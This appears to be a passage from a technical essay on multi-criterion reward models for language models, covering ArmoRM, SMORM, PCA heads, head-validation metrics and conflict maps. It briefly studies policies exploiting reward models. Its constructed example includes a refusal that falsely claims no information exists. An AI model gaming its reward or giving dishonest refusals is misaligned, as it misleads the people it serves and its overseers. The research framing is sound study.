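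| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safety |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | One general score |
| Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| OpenOrca | 13,000 | Score from a judge model |
| Math preferences | 2,400 | Shares UltraFeedback's instruction-following head |

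Every rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with "safe" as 1 and "unsafe" as 0. Missing labels are masked, so a HelpSteer example trains five heads and a BeaverTails example trains one. Similar criteria, such as the two kinds of helpfulness, have separate heads because people rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback under different instructions. This separation could help measure conflict, since disagreement between the two helpfulness heads shows how much can come from the raters and the data instead of from the criteria. Coverage of the three main criteria is uneven, though, with one safety head trained on risky prompts and one honesty head trained on GPT-4's ratings.

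Most of the 19 scores rose with verbosity. To correct this, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$r'_j = r_j - \lambda_j\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_j$ so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation (agreement between two orderings) with verbosity on UltraFeedback. If they had used ordinary correlation instead, $\lambda_j$ would be $\rho\,\sigma_j/\sigma_v$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the uncorrected score and the verbosity score, and $\sigma_j$ and $\sigma_v$ are their standard deviations. For example, if $\rho = 0.6$, $\sigma_j = 0.2$ and $\sigma_v = 0.1$, then $\lambda_j = 1.2$. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.80 and a verbosity score of 0.5 then drops to 0.20, while a shorter one with scores of 0.75 and 0.3 drops to 0.39 and now ranks higher.

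The correction works on average over UltraFeedback, so length may still affect scores on other kinds of prompt. It also penalises answers that are long because they contain more useful information, and it changes how much the criteria seem to agree. Suppose two scores have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and 0.6 each with verbosity. After the correction, their correlation with each other falls to $(0.5 - 0.36)/(1 - 0.36) \approx 0.22$. More than half of the apparent agreement came from their shared correlation with length, so measured conflict may be much smaller on raw scores than on corrected ones.

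The last part is a gating network, which decides how much each score counts for a given prompt. It takes the backbone's features for the prompt alone, $f(x)$, and outputs 19 weights $g_j(x)$ that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_j g_j(x)\, r'_j(x,y)$$

Suppose response A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and response B scores 0.3 and 0.9. If the gate puts 70% of the weight on safety, B wins by 0.72 to 0.38. If it puts 5% on safety, as it might for a maths question, A wins by 0.77 to 0.33. The gate doesn't use the response, so it applies the same weights to both answers to a prompt. Its weights can't be negative, so it couldn't have cancelled the verbosity bias on its own.

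Wang and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley–Terry loss on ten comparison datasets, keeping the backbone and the heads frozen. They multiplied $R$ by a trainable factor that started at 100, since averages of scores between 0 and 1 differ very little. Multiplying a gap of 0.02 by 100 raises the preference probability from 0.505 to 0.88. Because the gate learns from these comparisons, its weights follow the trade-offs made by the people and models who labelled them, which developers may not endorse. Other ways to combine scores let developers choose the trade-offs themselves.

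ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for a single-score Llama-3 8B Bradley–Terry model, the one that supplied its backbone.

| RewardBench category | ArmoRM | Single-score model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Chat Hard | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| Prior Sets (half weight) | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Overall | 89.0 | 83.6 |

Wang and colleagues credit ArmoRM's design for its gains, but the model was also trained on about 585,000 rated examples and a million comparisons beyond the backbone's training data. The extra data included code ratings and 80,000 comparisons of step-by-step maths, which may explain much of the gain in reasoning. A single-head model trained on the same extra data would have been a fairer baseline.

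### What the 2024 scores are worth now

The RewardBench scores of ArmoRM and NVIDIA's models date from 2024, and the benchmark no longer separates the best reward models. By May 2025, top scores had passed 95, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* called the benchmark no longer relevant for the best models. GPT-4 also labelled some of the "correct" answers in RewardBench's Chat Hard section, which favours models trained on GPT-4's judgements. NVIDIA's best 2024 model was within 2.2 points of a rival on the parts of Chat Hard labelled by people, but 11 to 19 points behind on the parts labelled by GPT-4. ArmoRM was trained partly on GPT-4's ratings and gained most on Chat Hard, so some of that gain may be spurious.

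Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 as a harder successor to RewardBench, mostly from unpublished human prompts. Each prompt has four responses, so random guessing would score 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and the best one in their 2025 table reached 84.1. RM-Bench, another replacement, tests whether a model prefers a plain correct answer to a polished one with an error. Scores on RM-Bench are also nearing the maximum. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists two older Skywork models at 64.7 and 67.6, and a newer one, trained on 40 million comparisons, at 96.0.

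*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) still reports RewardBench results, alongside RM-Bench. Researchers also still study ArmoRM, the only one of the five models in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) with separate criterion scores. The Skywork models achieve high accuracy with a single score, so high accuracy doesn't require separate scores. The reason to use separate scores is the information they give about a response.

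### SMORM: training both kinds of head together

Comparisons are much easier to collect than good ratings on several criteria, so criterion heads often lag behind single-score models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tried to close this gap with SMORM, which trains both kinds of head on one backbone. A single-score head $w_S$ learns from comparisons, criterion heads $W_M$ learn from ratings, and the loss is the sum of the two:

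$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{comparisons}}\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top[f(x,y_c)-f(x,y_r)]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ratings}}\big\|W_M^\top f(x,y) - t\big\|^2$$

The two datasets don't need to contain the same prompts or responses. After training, a developer can use the single score, the average of the criterion scores, or the average of those two values.

Zhang and colleagues give two theoretical arguments. Their first theorem says that a high single score guarantees a minimum average criterion score:

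$$\bar r(x,y) \ge c\, r_S(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

Here $r_S$ is the single score, $\bar r$ is the average of the criterion scores, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are nonnegative constants. The theorem assumes that the features are bounded and vary in every direction, and that the criterion ratings, taken together, don't conflict with the overall preference. It also assumes that training has found the best possible heads.

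The guarantee is weak. When features are bounded, every score is bounded too, so for any $c$, some $\varepsilon$ makes the inequality true. The theorem is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small, but it doesn't require that. A higher single score also raises only the lower bound on the average. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, responses with single scores of 3 and 2 have lower bounds of 0.5 and 0, but their averages could be in the opposite order, at 0.6 and 0.9. Because the inequality covers only the average, harmlessness can fall as long as helpfulness rises enough. The assumption about the ratings excludes the case where the criteria as a whole oppose the overall preference.

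The second theorem is that, with enough data, joint training gives both kinds of head a lower expected error than training either alone. This is because both datasets help to estimate the same backbone parameters, so the estimates vary less. The theorem requires one setting of those parameters that is right for both tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova's results suggest that small networks may not have one, at least when the tasks are helpfulness and harmlessness.

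The experiments are stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a policy could exploit the reward model on prompts unlike its training data. They trained SMORM on 80,000 Skywork comparisons and on HelpSteer2 ratings, keeping only rated examples that also appeared among the comparisons, so the ratings added labels but no new text. They then optimised a policy on prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, with $n$ up to 405. A separate 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, scored the results.

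With Gemma 2B as backbone and policy, each existing defence failed in either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling. A method that adds text generation to the reward model's training did well in reinforcement learning, but its gold score fell in best-of-$n$ sampling. A method that separates quality from length did the reverse. Averaging a single-score model and a separately trained multi-criterion model beat both methods in reinforcement learning, but in best-of-$n$ sampling it fell below even a plain single-score model, because the criterion scores were poor. SMORM's gold score was clearly the highest in both tests, and its single-score head did about as well alone as with the criterion scores added. With the larger Mistral 7B backbone, the baselines were not clearly exploited, though SMORM still scored higher. The gold model scores overall preference, so these results don't show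 whether the policies stayed honest or harmless.

Joint training also improved accuracy. With Mistral 7B and 40,000 comparisons, it raised the accuracy of the averaged criterion scores from 66.0 to 79.9 on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench. An 8-billion-parameter version with its own gating network matched ArmoRM's 90.4 on RewardBench (excluding the Prior Sets category). It used 20,000 rated examples, compared with ArmoRM's 585,000, but started from a newer Llama model.

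In the Mistral result, the average of the five HelpSteer2 criterion scores rose from 54.3 to 83.6 on RewardBench's safety category, even though HelpSteer2 has no harmlessness ratings. This improvement must have come from the comparisons, through the shared features. The helpfulness head may therefore have started to reward safe refusals, which would improve its benchmark score and hide a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues report combined scores, not the accuracy of each head on its own criterion, so their results don't show whether this happened.

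### Finding directions without labels

Decomposed reward models are trained without criterion labels. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computes the feature difference $z = f(x,y_c) - f(x,y_r)$ between the chosen and rejected responses in each of about 550,000 ordinary comparisons. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction in which these differences vary most, followed by the perpendicular direction with the next most variation, and so on. Each direction becomes the weights of one head, giving 2,048 heads for Gemma 2B and 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B. The sign of a direction is arbitrary, so someone has to determine which end people prefer.

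Luo and colleagues motivate PCA by an approximation to Bradley–Terry training. They centre the differences so that they average zero, add a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ on large weights, and expand the gradient for small scores. Setting it to zero gives

$$\Sigma w = \frac{2\lambda}{c}\, w$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the differences. This has the form of the equation that defines PCA's directions. But the expansion is $1-\sigma(u) \approx \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 u$, which makes $c$ equal to $-\tfrac14$. The right-hand side is then a negative multiple of $w$, which a covariance matrix can't produce unless $w$ is zero. Centring has removed the average difference between chosen and rejected responses, and with it much of the information about what people prefer. Luo and colleagues call the link approximate, but it is weaker than that, so the case for the method depends on its results.

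Some heads matched recognisable qualities. With a Gemma 2B reward model as the backbone, head 9 picked the funnier response 96.4% of the time, against 69.0% for a trained single head. Choosing the best of 100 heads on the test data inflates the score, but if 100 heads guessed at random on 80 pairs each, the best would score only about 64%.

The heads can also adapt to a new preference from a few examples. Luo and colleagues weighted each of the top 100 PCA heads by how well it fitted five labelled comparisons. Accuracy on five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour, reached 90.0%, against 71.4% for the single head. Random heads weighted the same way reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having many heads. On RewardBench's safety category, the best random heads did slightly better than the PCA heads. PCA mattered more with features from an ordinary instruction-tuned model,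 where PCA heads reached 79.6% on the five qualities and random heads 63.0%.

The method doesn't need labels for each criterion, but the resulting heads have no names. Luo and colleagues didn't examine them one by one, and they warn that some could capture harmful preferences. PCA also forces the directions to be perpendicular and their scores to be uncorrelated across the training data. It could therefore never produce separate heads for helpfulness and correctness, which have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2. A table of how often each pair of PCA heads disagrees would reflect the method more than any tension between human values.

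Luo and colleagues compared qualities by using labelled examples to work out the head weights for each one, then correlating the lists of weights. The correlation was about 0.87 between storytelling and humour, and -0.46 between scientific rigour and general chat. A negative value means that two qualities rely on different heads. These correlations don't give a conflict rate, because the weights for each quality came from different prompts and responses.

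## Testing each head with ROC AUC and rank correlation

A head trained on honesty labels may have learned to score length or politeness instead. Developers check for this by comparing each head's scores with new labels for its criterion. The right measure depends on whether those labels are yes-or-no judgements, ratings or comparisons.

### Six responses to one question

The rest of the discussion uses a constructed example in which a user asks how to stop taking a prescribed medicine. A policy writes six responses, and each of a reward model's three heads scores every response from 0 to 1. Raters then judge whether each response is harmful and rank all six by helpfulness, meaning only how well they serve the request.

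| Response | Helpfulness score | Honesty score | Harmlessness score | Raters: harmful? | Raters: helpfulness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: detailed plan for stopping within a week | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Yes | 2 |
| R2: short, clear instructions for stopping today | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes | 1 |
| R3: frank account of withdrawal symptoms and how doctors lower the dose | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | No | 4 |
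| R4: general advice, with a suggestion to phone the doctor first | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | No | 3 |
| R5: suggestion to ask a pharmacist, with little else | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | No | 5 |
| R6: refusal, with a false claim that no information exists | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | No | 6 |

### Yes-or-no labels

For yes-or-no labels the usual measure is ROC AUC, the probability that a head scores a randomly chosen good example above a randomly chosen bad one. With $n_+$ good examples, $n_-$ bad ones and scores $s$, it is

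$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i \in \text{good}}\;\sum_{j \in \text{bad}}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Big)$$

A tie counts as half, so random scores give 0.5 on average.

Four of the six responses are harmless and two are harmful, which makes eight harmless-harmful pairs. R4, R5 and R6 have higher harmlessness scores than both harmful responses, so the head orders all six of their pairs correctly. R3 scores 0.3, which is above R1 (0.2) but below R2 (0.4), so one of its two pairs is correct. The head therefore orders 7 of the 8 pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.875.

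ROC AUC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of harmless responses accepted against the share of harmful ones accepted as a developer lowers the score threshold for acceptance. In the example, the developer first accepts R5, R6 and R4, which are 75% of the harmless responses, and then R2 (harmful), R3 (harmless) and R1 (harmful). The area under this curve is $0.5 \times 0.75 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.875$, the same number as before.

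AUC is harder to inflate than accuracy. If 95% of responses are harmless, a classifier that labels everything harmless is right 95% of the time, but its AUC is 0.5. The developer can't use AUC to choose a threshold, though. Here no threshold works perfectly, because any threshold that accepts R3 also accepts R2.

### Rankings, ratings and comparisons

When raters put responses in order, Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the head's order matches. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of response $i$, and none of the $n$ responses tie,

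$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The helpfulness head ranks the responses R1, R2, R3, R4, R5, R6, while the raters rank them R2, R1, R4, R3, R5, R6. Four responses differ by one place and two match, so the squared differences add up to 4. The rank correlation is therefore $\rho = 1 - 24/210 = 0.886$.

Spearman correlation also works for ratings. A five-point scale produces many ties, so tied responses share the average of their ranks, and Spearman is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks.

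Kendall's tau counts pairs instead. Six responses make 15 pairs. The head and the raters order 13 of them the same way and 2 in opposite ways, so tau is $(13-2)/15 = 0.733$. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. The pairwise accuracy here is $13/15 = 0.867$. Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so one response far out of place lowers it more than several small swaps do.

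When the labels are comparisons, pairwise accuracy for each criterion is enough to test the heads. Rater errors limit how high this accuracy can realistically go. If a rater picks the wrong response on a quarter of pairs, even a perfect head will match that rater's labels only 75% of the time.

| Label | Suitable measure | Random scores | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | ROC AUC | 0.5 | 0.875 (harmlessness) |
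| Ranking or ratings | Spearman's rho | 0 | 0.886 (helpfulness) |
| Ranking or ratings | Kendall's tau | 0 | 0.733 (helpfulness) |
| Comparison | Pairwise accuracy | 0.5 | 0.867 (helpfulness) |

### Calibration, gaps and the top of the ranking

All four measures depend only on the order of the scores, so they miss errors in the scores' size, such as poor calibration. If a harmlessness score of 0.7 is meant as a probability, about 70% of responses with that score should be harmless. The Brier score tests this by averaging the squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome (1 for harmless, 0 for harmful), so lower is better. It is 0.14 for the harmlessness head. Halving all six scores raises it to 0.31 but leaves the AUC at 0.875.

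The gaps between scores matter too. Suppose the helpfulness head gave R1 to R5 scores falling from 0.54 to 0.50, and R6 a score of 0.1. It would still rank the responses in the same order, so its Spearman correlation and pairwise accuracy wouldn't change. But a policy that mostly writes responses like R1 to R5 would get nearly the same reward for each, so it would have little to learn from.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed this problem for policy-gradient methods, the reinforcement learning algorithms normally used in RLHF. They defined reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt, and proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to this variance to the power $-1/3$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this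 lower bound is ten times larger.

Razin and colleagues also trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each of six reward models, after putting the models' scores on the same scale. They used ArmoRM in place of human judgement. One of the six ranked responses in exactly the same order as ArmoRM but with much smaller gaps between scores, and the policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, improvement had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and -0.51 with accuracy on standard test responses. The second correlation is negative partly because one model was built to be accurate but uninformative, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively related to improvement. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94. High variance alone isn't enough, since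 training against a public reward model with large gaps but poor accuracy raised that model's own score the most without producing the best policy.

Malik and colleagues test the gaps between scores in the Ties subset of RewardBench 2. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest-scored correct answer and the highest-scored wrong one should be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. If a model gives "red" 0.9, "green" 0.7 and "brown" 0.6, the order is right, but the gap between the two correct answers is twice the gap between "green" and "brown".

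Order-based measures also give mistakes at the top of the ranking no more weight than mistakes lower down. In the worked example, the helpfulness head scores R1 highest but the raters prefer R2, so best-of-$n$ sampling would pick the wrong response. If the head had instead swapped R3 with R4 and R5 with R6, the Spearman correlation would still be 0.886, but the head would rank R2 first.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports best-of-$n$ accuracy, which counts a list of responses as correct only if the reward model puts the winner above every loser. On harmlessness, ArmoRM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as a judge, had pairwise accuracies of 66.3% and 66.1%, but their best-of-$n$ accuracies were 49.7% and 29.9%. The exact figures are uncertain because GPT-4 supplied the labels, and it agreed with human annotators on 78% of harmlessness pairs in a small check. Still, models with nearly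 equal pairwise accuracy clearly can differ widely in how often they rank the winner first.

### The pooling trap

A test set usually covers many prompts, and pooling all the responses to compute one AUC can give a badly wrong answer for heads trained on comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so a head can give every response to one prompt a high score and every response to another a low one without increasing the loss.

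Suppose a head scores the good response 0.3 and the bad one 0.1 on one prompt, and 0.9 and 0.6 on another. It orders both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. Pooling the four responses creates four good-bad pairs. The head orders three of them correctly, but it scores the good response from the first prompt (0.3) below the bad response from the second (0.6), so its pooled AUC is 0.75.

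Pooling can also make a useless head look good. For example, a risky prompt might have one harmless response and three harmful ones, while an ordinary prompt has three harmless and one harmful. If a head scores every response to the risky prompt 0.2 and every response to the ordinary prompt 0.8, its AUC within each prompt is 0.5 because the scores are tied. Its pooled AUC is 0.75 because most of the harmless responses belong to the prompt with the higher scores. A head that orders the responses to each prompt correctly can have the same pooled AUC as one that has only learned to recognise risky prompts.

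The simplest fix is to compute the AUC within each prompt and average the results, leaving out prompts whose responses all have the same label. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) instead rescales each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1 before pooling them. This removes any constant added to all of a prompt's scores and raises the AUC in the two-pair example from 0.75 to 1.

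With more responses, rescaling can still leave some error. Suppose a head gives two good responses to one prompt scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and a bad one 0.1. On another prompt, it gives a good response 0.9 and two bad ones 0.8 and 0.1. After rescaling, the 0.5 stays at 0.5 and the 0.8 becomes 0.875, so that good response still scores below that bad one. The pooled AUC is therefore 8/9, although the head orders every good-bad pair within each prompt correctly.

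The right AUC depends on how the developer will use the scores. In RLHF, the policy chooses responses, not prompts, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which policy is best, and the within-prompt AUC is the relevant one. A developer who plans to block every response below a fixed harmlessness score needs scores that mean the same thing on every prompt, so a low pooled AUC is a problem for this use. Heads trained on absolute ratings are more likely to give scores that are comparable across prompts, but they still need checking.

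### Does the head measure its own criterion?

A head can agree well with its labels while measuring something other than its criterion. For example, if the honest responses in a test set are also the longer ones, a head that measures length will agree with the honesty labels. Researchers can test for this with pairs of responses that differ on only one criterion.

A researcher could test the honesty head in the worked example by changing the medicine's approval year in R4. The honesty score should fall, while the harmlessness score should hardly change. Changing a dose would be a worse test, because a wrong dose makes the response both false and dangerous. The researcher could test the harmlessness head by keeping the facts the same but replacing a suggestion to phone the doctor with one to wait and see. Helpfulness is harder to isolate, since a false or dangerous answer is often also less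 useful.

Language models can produce such pairs in bulk. For some of the wrong answers in RewardBench 2's factuality test, Malik and colleagues told a model to make subtle factual errors. They kept an answer only if two other models, judging its accuracy independently, agreed. Anyone reusing these answers to test separate heads would also have to check that the other criteria hadn't changed.

A broader test compares every head with every kind of label. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed this kind of table for personality and ability tests. They argued that a test is valid if it agrees with a different way of measuring the same trait (convergent validity) and doesn't agree too closely with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). They set four requirements, which can be adapted to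 reward models as follows:

1. Each head agrees with human labels for its own criterion clearly better than chance.
2. It agrees with those labels more closely than with labels for other criteria, and no other head predicts them better.
3. It agrees with those labels more closely than with the model's other heads.
4. The criteria are related to one another in the same pattern among the heads as among the human labels.

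Tests of people often failed these requirements. In one study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy but at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty, so the method of measurement mattered far more than the trait. Campbell and Fiske traced the idea of such errors to the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike had suspected in 1920 when ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63.

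The worked example has two kinds of human label, so it can fill part of the table:

| Head | Spearman with raters' helpfulness ranking | AUC on raters' harmlessness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.886 | 0 |
| Honesty | 0.486 | 0.375 |
| Harmlessness | -0.657 | 0.875 |

Each column has its highest value where it should. But the AUC of 0 shows that helpfulness and harm are related on this prompt, because the helpfulness head scores both harmful responses above all four harmless ones. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 1, so a low helpfulness score predicts harmlessness here better than the harmlessness head does, with its AUC of 0.875. A test of whether the harmlessness head has learned anything besides unhelpfulness should use responses that are about equally helpful, or prompts where the helpful responses are also the harmless ones.

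The test labels should also come from a different source than the training labels. Campbell and Fiske distinguished reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which is agreement between very different ones. If an honesty head was trained on GPT-4's ratings, testing it on more of those ratings measures something close to reliability. The head could have copied GPT-4's bias toward phrases such as "I'm not certain" and still score well. Human labels or questions with known answers would be a stronger test. ArmoRM's paired heads, one trained on human ratings and one on GPT-4's, could be used for a small table comparing the two sources, although the heads share a backbone.

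*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the same ideas to language models. It gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should also score above average on the other.

### MRMBench: probing a reward model on six criteria

Most public reward models have a single head, so they have no separate harmlessness or correctness scores to test. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) instead tested the backbone's features in *Probing Preference Representations*. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but not honesty. The harmlessness labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF and the others from HelpSteer.

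For each criterion, they froze the reward model, trained a new linear classifier on its features using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses, and measured the classifier's accuracy on about 1,000 others. The easy version of the task has two classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds a middle class. If the classifier does well, the features contain information about the criterion. The reward model's own head may not use that information, so a good result shows only that a useful head is possible.

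Wang and colleagues found that no reward model ranked high on all six criteria. They suggested that the training data may concentrate on some criteria, or that the usual training methods balance several criteria poorly. Four of their results on the easy version show where the models differed most:

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
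| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 82.2 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3 | 70.9 | 74.5 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 81.2 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |

Harmlessness varies by more than 36 points among these four, while every other column varies by less than 3. With about 1,000 test responses, an accuracy near 72% has a standard error of 1.4 points. Many of the differences in rank on the other criteria could therefore be due to chance.

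Some classifiers probably learned only which class was more common. Five reward models score exactly 90.9% on complexity. RM-Gemma-2B scores 54.5% on harmlessness in the easy version and 45.5% in the hard version, which add up to exactly 100%. A classifier would get those figures if it called every response harmful in the easy version and every response harmless in the hard one. The published row for UltraRM-13B has almost the same values as the row for RM-Gemma-2B, but shifted one column to the left, so the 90.9% listed under coherence is probably a misprint. Reporting ROC AUC for the two-class tasks would have exposed constant guesses, because they score 0.5 however common each class is.

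The benchmark's results still tracked the quality of trained policies. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models, using two backbones and 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, then trained a policy against each with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method). For every criterion, the correlation between the classifier's accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. But the ten reward models differed only in backbone and amount of data, and more data could improve accuracy on all six criteria at once. If so, accuracy on verbosity might predict a policy's harmlessness just as well as accuracy on harmlessness does. Correlating accuracy on each criterion with the win rates on all six would have tested this.

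They also used the features to decide when to trust a score. During PPO training, they discarded any response whose features were far from the typical features of every labelled class. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons, against about 57% with ordinary PPO and 54% when they discarded the same number of responses at random. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Which measures predict a better policy

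A reward model's test results matter mainly because they may predict how good the policy will be. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compares a reward model's error on a test set with how much worse the policy becomes when trained on that model instead of on the true reward. Measuring the drop in policy quality takes a lot of compute because it requires training a separate policy for each reward model.

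Frick and colleagues did this for nine reward models, with people as the judges. They generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had every reward model score them. For each prompt, they paired the top-scoring response with another chosen by random rank. They then trained nine copies of the Llama model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

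Pairwise accuracy on human comparisons was the best predictor of how the policies ranked, with a correlation of about 0.77. A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories of prompt predicted the ranking slightly better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because training can exploit any weak spot. ROC AUC also predicted well on questions with checkable answers, where it measures how well a reward model separates right from wrong responses written by the same language model. On pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, even the best reward model picked the correct one only 69% of the time, and ArmoRM 61%. Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively related to the policies' results.

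Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no relationship with policy quality in this experiment, but that isn't evidence against using them to test a head, because Frick and colleagues computed them on rankings of 20 language models, where each model's position averages over many prompts. In the worked example, Spearman correlation is computed on responses to a single prompt, which is much closer to what pairwise accuracy measures.

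The experiment's design also favoured accuracy. DPO received only the order of the responses, so the gaps between scores couldn't affect training, whereas they can in the method Razin and colleagues used. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The policies' ratings were also close together, with four of the nine no higher than the original Llama model's.

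Later experiments suggest that a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of best-of-$n$ sampling better than it predicts the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on standard tests, and the models' average results had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. When they trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models, the benchmark scores were mainly useful for identifying the weak ones. Reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 all gave similarly good results when the model and its training prompts suited the policy. This fits the theory, in which a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-$n$ sampling but can still train a policy slowly.

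Results from 2026 are mixed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models match individual users' preferences, compared its ranking of reward models with their rankings when used for best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO. The Spearman correlations were 0.26 and 0.37 respectively, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two other benchmarks. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of generative reward models' verdicts was only weakly related to the quality of the trained policies, but a measure that also checked the models' written reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one benchmark. A head that outputs only a number has no written reasons to check, so the nearest equivalent is to test it on pairs that differ on one criterion.

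*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that accuracy is too coarse a measure because it counts every error as harmful, although errors affect training differently. For instance, ranking two responses in the wrong order does no harm if the policy would never generate either one, while a small error on its most common responses could affect every step of training.

A reward model's measured accuracy depends on which responses the test uses. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on responses from the policy and another only on responses already in UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback's responses was more accurate on those responses (76.2% to 63.0%) but less accurate on the policy's own (58.7% to 66.0%), which are the ones a reward model has to score during policy training. For a model with separate heads, this means collecting helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness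 labels on the current policy's responses, and new ones as the policy changes.

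## Measuring conflict from labels and scores

Once each head has passed its own tests, developers can compare the heads using a conflict map, a table showing how much each pair of criteria disagrees about the same responses. Each pair has its own cell, so three criteria need three cells and ArmoRM's 19 heads would need 171.

### Building a conflict map

Making a map takes four steps:

1. Choose prompts that match the intended use, and sample several responses to each.
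2. Label or score every response on every criterion.
3. For each pair of criteria, compute the conflict rate and Spearman's rank correlation within each prompt, then average over prompts.
4. Calculate a confidence interval for each average.

The responses should vary, because a policy already trained hard for harmlessness may refuse most risky requests in nearly the same words, which leaves little to compare. The pairs should also be a random sample, although labelling them all is expensive. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) generate three responses to each of 1,000 prompts in each of six rounds, giving 3,000 pairs a round. Labelling every pair on three criteria would take 54,000 labels over the six rounds. Their method uses only 1,800, because after a random first round it requests a label on a criterion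 only when that label seems likely to change the policy. The resulting data are suitable for training but not for measuring conflict, since the pairs aren't random and many may have a label on only one criterion.

Step 3 compares responses to the same prompt because pooling responses across prompts can hide conflicts. Suppose two responses to a risky prompt score 0.2 and 0.3 for helpfulness, and 0.3 and 0.2 for harmlessness. Two responses to an ordinary prompt score 0.8 and 0.9 for helpfulness, and 0.9 and 0.8 for harmlessness. The two criteria rank the responses in opposite orders on each prompt, so the conflict rate within prompts is 100% and the rank correlation is -1. Pooling the four responses gives a conflict rate of 33% and a rank correlation of 0.6, because the responses to the ordinary prompt score higher on both criteria.

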